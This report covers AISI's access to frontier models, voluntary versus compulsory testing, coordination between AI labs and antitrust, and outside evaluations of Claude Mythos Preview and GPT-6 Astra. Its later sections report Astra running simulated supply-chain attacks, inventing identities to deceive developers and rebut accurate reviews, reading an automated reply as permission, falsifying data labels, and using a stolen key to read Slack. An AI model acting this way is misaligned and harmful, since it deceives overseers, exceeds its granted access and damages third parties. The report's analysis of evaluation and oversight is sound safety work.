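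Within weeks this looked less secure. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and on 9 September the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report in Parliament. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes the reply from Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that AI posed risks to national security and could also help with them. The Cabinet Office added that AISI still collaborated closely with Anthropic, and that the previous week it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

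The withheld model was Mythos 5.1. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". Anthropic had therefore not singled out Britain, but AISI, which had tested the first Mythos five months earlier, could not examine the new one.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Ross Kelly (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had replied to him by the time he published. A senior American official told Politico that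 these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

If it was an established policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing Astra before release about three weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with Astra by then, or officials may have since started to apply the policy more strictly, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

Asking a tester to wait its turn can have the same effect as excluding it from pre-release testing, because outside evaluators have sometimes had only about a week with a model before its launch. If the American review takes up that week, AISI gets the model when customers do, and its findings cannot delay the release. It could still test the public version, but without the unfiltered models and internal signals that made the 2025 work so productive, unless the developer chose to supply them afterwards.

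On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His written statement described weeks of work with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access", including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and in talks at the United Nations in New York. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* said the minister's lobbying had reversed a White House ban. But the Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

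It is hard to tell from the announcement how much AISI had recovered. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, while the only model Narayan named, Argon, belongs to Google. Google had started releasing Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts on 30 September and was voluntarily giving the American government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. So AISI was testing Argon before the public could use it, but possibly not before the first outside users could.

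Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If Politico's sources were right, AISI needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government, and its agreements with developers offer little protection when that government objects. The US government has plenty of leverage. In June it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable models that were already public. A company under such pressure at home is unlikely to risk much for a voluntary arrangement with Britain.

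Testing by consent also makes AISI's record harder to interpret, because a company could withhold models it expects to do badly. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, which it kept from everyone outside the United States. But outsiders cannot rule out such withholding in general from the completed tests alone.

One argument for the voluntary arrangement is that it got AISI very deep access in 2025, and the companies fixed much of what the testers found. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that makes the company's engineers helpful.

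### Whether to make testing compulsory

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Transformer, Peter Kyle told The Times in February 2025 that the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal requirements, and that he was confident President Trump would not oppose this. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026.

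Narayan has kept the option open without committing to it. On 20 May 2026, an MP asked him whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. He began by pointing to existing regulations that apply to AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). These rules take effect once people are using a system, so they do little to help a tester who wants to see it beforehand.

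He went further in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. He told Reuters that if regulation to force testing before deployment came to seem a way of keeping the public safe, "of course, we will look at it", but added that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. In September a Commons committee asked the government, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

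The October speech included a promise to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures that came with it were more modest. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of AI incidents and near misses and to protect hospitals and utilities against systems that escape human control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the package. She pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even incident reporting might bind only the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack, not the companies whose AI carried it out.

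Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more testing of models, as Amy Ingham (2026) reported in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the newsletter writer oliritchie argued that in 2024 Labour's promise had rested on abilities that AI might one day have, and that Mythos had since shown such abilities by finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

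A British law would probably have changed the argument in September, though perhaps not the outcome. In IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, suggested making transparency "a condition of operating here". If Parliament applied the same idea to testing, no company could sell a frontier model in Britain until AISI had examined it. A company that the White House had told to wait would then have to launch late in Britain and lose some sales, which would at least bring the dispute into the open. But British customers would also have to go without the product, and the government would come under pressure to give way.

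A condition on sales would also miss some important models. It would not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California, and it could do little about published weights, which anyone in Britain can download from abroad. Narayan acknowledged the second problem in his speech, when he said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island".

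### AISI's letter and the plan for the G20

By November, AISI was concerned about models that never leave the laboratory. On 29 November its two directors wrote to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities might outgrow people's means of supervising and controlling it unless something changed.

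Part of the evidence came from AISI's measurements. In December 2025 it had reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to IT Pro. These figures concern hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about how soon AI could take over AI research.

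The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, they added that no known method fully ensures a model always acts as its developers intend.

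AISI says it could not currently certify that the safeguards of a much more powerful system would hold. This matters for compulsory testing because AISI would probably do the tests. A law that made release depend on such a certificate would either block many releases or push AISI to sign certificates it did not believe.

Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, on 30 November. He said he would make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year at the head of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He hoped its leaders would sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027, and he proposed four principles for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should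 serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should be kept from using it.

The principle about independent experts comes closest to a call for outside assessment. Burnham's wording would let experts check a developer's work, but it does not specify who would choose them, whether they would see a model before release, or what would happen if they found the risks badly managed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could supply some of the expertise. It announced closer work with the Australian institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June, and Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries.

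A compact would be worth much less without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham conceded the world had to move faster than the 2027 summit. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman. Sunak had met the same three men in 2023.

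## How rival laboratories cooperate on security, and why some want a common rule

Both AISI and rival companies need a developer's consent to test its unreleased models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, but only those already released. Each ran evaluations it had built for its own systems, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the first major exercise of its kind.

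### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

Both companies wanted to know what harmful things the models would try to do if they had the chance, and did not examine how often such chances arise in real life. They tested the models through the API, the interface that software developers pay to use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could run its tests.

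Anthropic examined OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, had a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 invent situations and play the people in them. They averaged scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had written the answers.

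GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, plan attacks on sporting events and make improvised bombs, often after just a direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but tended to need a more elaborate pretext. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of the tests. It was also the only one of the six models, two of them from Anthropic, that did not struggle with sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). But even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

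OpenAI found different weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models resisted every attack in one set of these tests. In another case, Opus 4's reasoning identified the trick and concluded that it should return nothing, but the model then printed the password. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented facts more often.

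The exchange could not delay a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, before the reports came out, and Anthropic had not tested it. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. Unfamiliarity with the other company's products also caused problems. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of the transcripts.

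A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But Bowman and colleagues expect testing exchanges with rivals to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. Publishing the test materials lets other developers use them without negotiating.

### Sharing threats through the Frontier Model Forum

The laboratories also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was not a member.

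In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws in models, such as a working jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It also covers threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

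According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members share only what they choose to, and their lawyers helped define the agreement's scope. The full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how members would enforce the agreement, if at all, as a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out. A company that kept a dangerous discovery to itself might face no consequences.

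These categories do not include how long a company tests a model or when it plans to release it. A company loses little by warning a rival about a jailbreak, and it may get a useful warning in return. It loses far more by holding back a finished model while the rival sells its own. Even for sharing security information, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wanted clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage companies to take part.

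### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

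OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on LinkedIn's figures for company size. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

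The endorsements committed the companies to very little. Neither company promised in its statement to delay a model, open its records or admit an inspector, and OpenAI placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter understated the danger. thezvi thought so many people at competing companies were able to sign because the wording was mild.

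### A game with two firms

A simple game illustrates the pressure described in the letter. Firm A is the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and firm B is its only rival, with an equally capable model. Each firm can assess its model fully or ship it early. The numbers below are invented and show what each firm earns.

| | B assesses fully | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A assesses fully** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
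| **A ships early** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Firm A earns more by shipping early, whatever firm B does. If B assesses fully, A earns 4 by shipping early and 3 by assessing. If B ships early, A earns 2 by shipping early and 1 by assessing. The same is true for B, so both ship early and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both assessed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

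A law could fine firms for shipping early. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Since shipping early brings an extra 1, an expected penalty above 1 makes full assessment the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one early release in four, the fine has to be more than 4. A firm that got caught would then lose more than it could have earned from the release, and a court might hesitate to impose a fine that large. Better inspection can make up for a smaller fine. If the regulator caught half of all early releases, a fine just above 2 would be enough.

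If the penalty is large enough, both firms assess their systems, each earns 3, and neither pays the fine. So even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to ask for a rule that restricts its own behaviour, as long as the rule also binds its competitors.

The game differs from the real industry in several ways. Companies release models repeatedly, so they can punish each other in later rounds. Suppose each firm assesses its models fully until the other cheats by shipping early, and then ships early itself in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 1 now, because it earns 4 instead of 3, but loses 1 in every later round, because it earns 2 instead of 3. If it values each round at least half as much as the one before, the later losses add up to at least 1, and it gains nothing overall by cheating. But each firm must be able to see what the other did, which is difficult when testing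 is private. The threat also does little to deter a firm that believes the next model could decide the whole race, because later rounds then hardly matter.

Liability can work like a fine. If people harmed by a hasty release can sue, and the firm expects lawsuits to cost it more than 1, the dilemma disappears without any new law. Reputation can have the same effect. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September 2026 that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument is quite convincing for a chatbot that insults customers or deletes their files, but much less so for a catastrophe that mostly hurts people who never bought anything from the company, and whose damage might exceed the value of everything the company owns.

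In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem of this kind. They listed conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to the numbers in the table: a larger gain when everyone cooperates (the 3), a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone (the 1), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 2).

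Trust, their other condition, does not help in the game above, because shipping early has the higher payoff even when the rival is certain to assess. But if shipping early while the rival assessed had a payoff of only 2.5, each firm would assess fully if it were sure the other would, and ship early otherwise. The firms could then manage without a fine if they had a reliable way to check on each other.

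### What happened to the companies' own promises

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements to avoid being the firm that earns 1 in the game. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

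In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both changes fit the game well, because they make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do. They do not prove that either company has released a less safe model as a result.

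In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its reason for not pausing first, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. If Anthropic meant this, it would not exploit a careful rival, and verification might be enough to hold it to a pause. Nobody can find out until there is a way to verify a pause. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a different view, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

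Contrary to the game's prediction, companies evidently can slow down alone, at least for weeks and after a serious scare. OpenAI paused the training of its own models after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams reported. No company heeded the 2023 open letter's call for a halt, which came with no assurance that rivals would stop.

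Amodei had long wanted companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top", but on 12 September 2026 he asked for coordination on pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the rate at which models improve, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might be able to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In his view, spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

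The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the co-founder's plan. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators to check whether it followed its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states while continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

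Embedded evaluators could tell companies whether their rivals were cheating, but Amodei's plan included no fine for it. A company caught cheating would be embarrassed, and its rivals might stop cooperating. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed the same day.

### When an agreement to wait is illegal

Earlier that month, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had called on the laboratories to work together on pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But companies that coordinated this way could be breaking federal law.

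Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, such as deals between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, a deal between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

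The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge, but rivals may not stop. If the companies sign a contract to stop, a court may condemn it per se. They could instead sign separate contracts with a single auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

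The companies need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to make a pause hold, and a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause was necessary for safety may not protect them from liability. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

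On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down largely through their executives' public replies to Amodei, and that the agreement began to take shape with the July letter (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The suit may well fail, because publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract to hold back products. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

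Amodei had foreseen some of this. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not ask it to join the companies' discussions, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. He feared that they were trying to keep challengers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver and said that his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

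Lehane is probably right about laboratories talking to each other. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and most of what members exchange through the Frontier Model Forum looks similar. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases, the kind of coordination Amodei wanted most. This uncertainty may also discourage cooperation that carries less legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worried that fear of an investigation could deter companies even from joint testing.

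How the companies describe an agreement may also matter. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the laboratories had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown. He said they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the law already protected agreements that prevent a catastrophe.

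But a shared standard can be anticompetitive too, if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Laboratories that adopt common standards, including those OpenAI has proposed, would have to remain free to exceed them.

The mildest remedy is official guidance. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry on a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In a Lawfare article that March, Felstead suggested that the agencies use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned collaboration. Stanley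 Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". However, neither guidance nor a reassuring answer would stop a state attorney general or a group of customers from suing.

Congress could give stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Act would only partly protect a pacing agreement. Lawyers were still arguing in mid-November about whether safety cooperation needs special treatment, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors that question.

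The simplest remedy would be a law that orders developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The law could also impose the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Five months later, Amodei set out principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

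## What outside testers found in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A law that orders developers to stop at a threshold works only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it. In 2026, outsiders tested two models with unusually strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The results for both were alarming, and each developer alone decided how to respond.

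### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to the security company Airbus Protect (2026), Anthropic limited access to partners who would use the model for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI published its test results on 13 April.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

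These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so this failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

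A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say how the model would do against better defences.

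According to a minister, AISI saw Mythos before its release. Anthropic had already restricted the model when AISI published its results, so the publication cannot have caused the restriction. Anthropic may have received the findings privately before it decided to restrict the model, though AISI did not say so.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only a few weeks had passed, and GPT-5.5's customers faced safeguards that AISI's testers did not.

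### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its own conclusion about Astra before any outside tester's findings were public. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework.

A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

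OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. On that test, Astra clearly beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

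By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model on 3 September and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

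Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, had Astra attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements over Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes how AISI tested what Astra does when nobody has asked for an attack. AISI gave Astra a difficult cyber exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not reach a real system. The tests ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

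In some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people build on. It invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI counted completed attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs, 6.3% of Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

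Clearer instructions prevented most of this behaviour. The system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and 2 in 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% rate is lower than the 29.2% that AISI published on 28 September. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but they may come from different runs or use different definitions of an attack.

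AISI ran these tests before the release, and OpenAI published a summary on launch day. So OpenAI knew about the behaviour and relied on its filters and monitoring to stop it. It attributed its earlier delays to its own evaluations and the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign that AISI's finding delayed the launch further.

OpenAI had tested for a similar tendency and got the opposite ranking. It gave Sol and Astra extremely hard cyber problems and planted a honeypot nearby, a tempting system they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in about 55% of runs and Astra in none. Both results can be correct, because the honeypot test covered only two planted services, while AISI simulated an internet full of other people's projects. But a regulator that had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra was much safer. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that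 seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### What three successes in ten attempts can prove

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which are too few to estimate its chance of success well. If that chance was the same on every attempt, the 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 7% to 65%. The model would finish three or more times in 2.5% of such ten-attempt experiments if its chance was 6.7%, and three or fewer times in 2.5% of them if its chance was 65.2%. Any value in between would make three successes less surprising.

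The newer version's 6 successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, a range that overlaps heavily with the first version's. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five by luck. It probably had improved, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first version could not. Mythos Preview's 3 successes to GPT-5.5's 2 are by themselves almost no evidence about which model is better.

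The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of completed attacks, because it distinguishes a run that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3. AISI also published how this average rose as the models used more computing power, which is more useful for comparing models than the three completions that news coverage focused on.

### Failures too rare to see

The absence of failures is even harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The tester can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 comparable uses.

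In general, after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 such runs.

In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarised in the system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. A tester with only 300 runs would have seen no falsification about 60% of the time. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, which even a very small test would have caught. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data could cause harm, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That result is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.015%, or 15 failures in 100,000 runs.

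These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers often repeat a few scenarios many times. If the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, the tester knows a lot about ten situations and little about the rest. Even if the model behaves perfectly in all ten, it could still fail in about a quarter of the situations the tester might have picked. Attackers make this worse because they look for situations where the model fails.

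OpenAI partly addressed the second assumption by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models in Codex, its programming tool, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last stage. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one run, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user for permission. The monitor found no cases in its most severe category, a deliberate wider plan, though the true rate could still be as high as about 5 or 6 in 100,000 tasks. This is much stronger evidence than 300 invented scenarios. But it comes from programming inside OpenAI, and OpenAI cautions that it is a weaker guide to what customers will do with the model.

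Testers also have to know what to look for. AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had already carried out against real projects. It called spotting failures that no earlier model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

### How hard the testers tried

A model that fails a task might have succeeded with more time, better tools or better instructions. Researchers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

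Computing is one common constraint on testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. In other work, AISI found that raising such limits changes both which tasks models can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be progressing. A government that tests every new model with last year's token limit may therefore underestimate what models can do and how fast they are improving.

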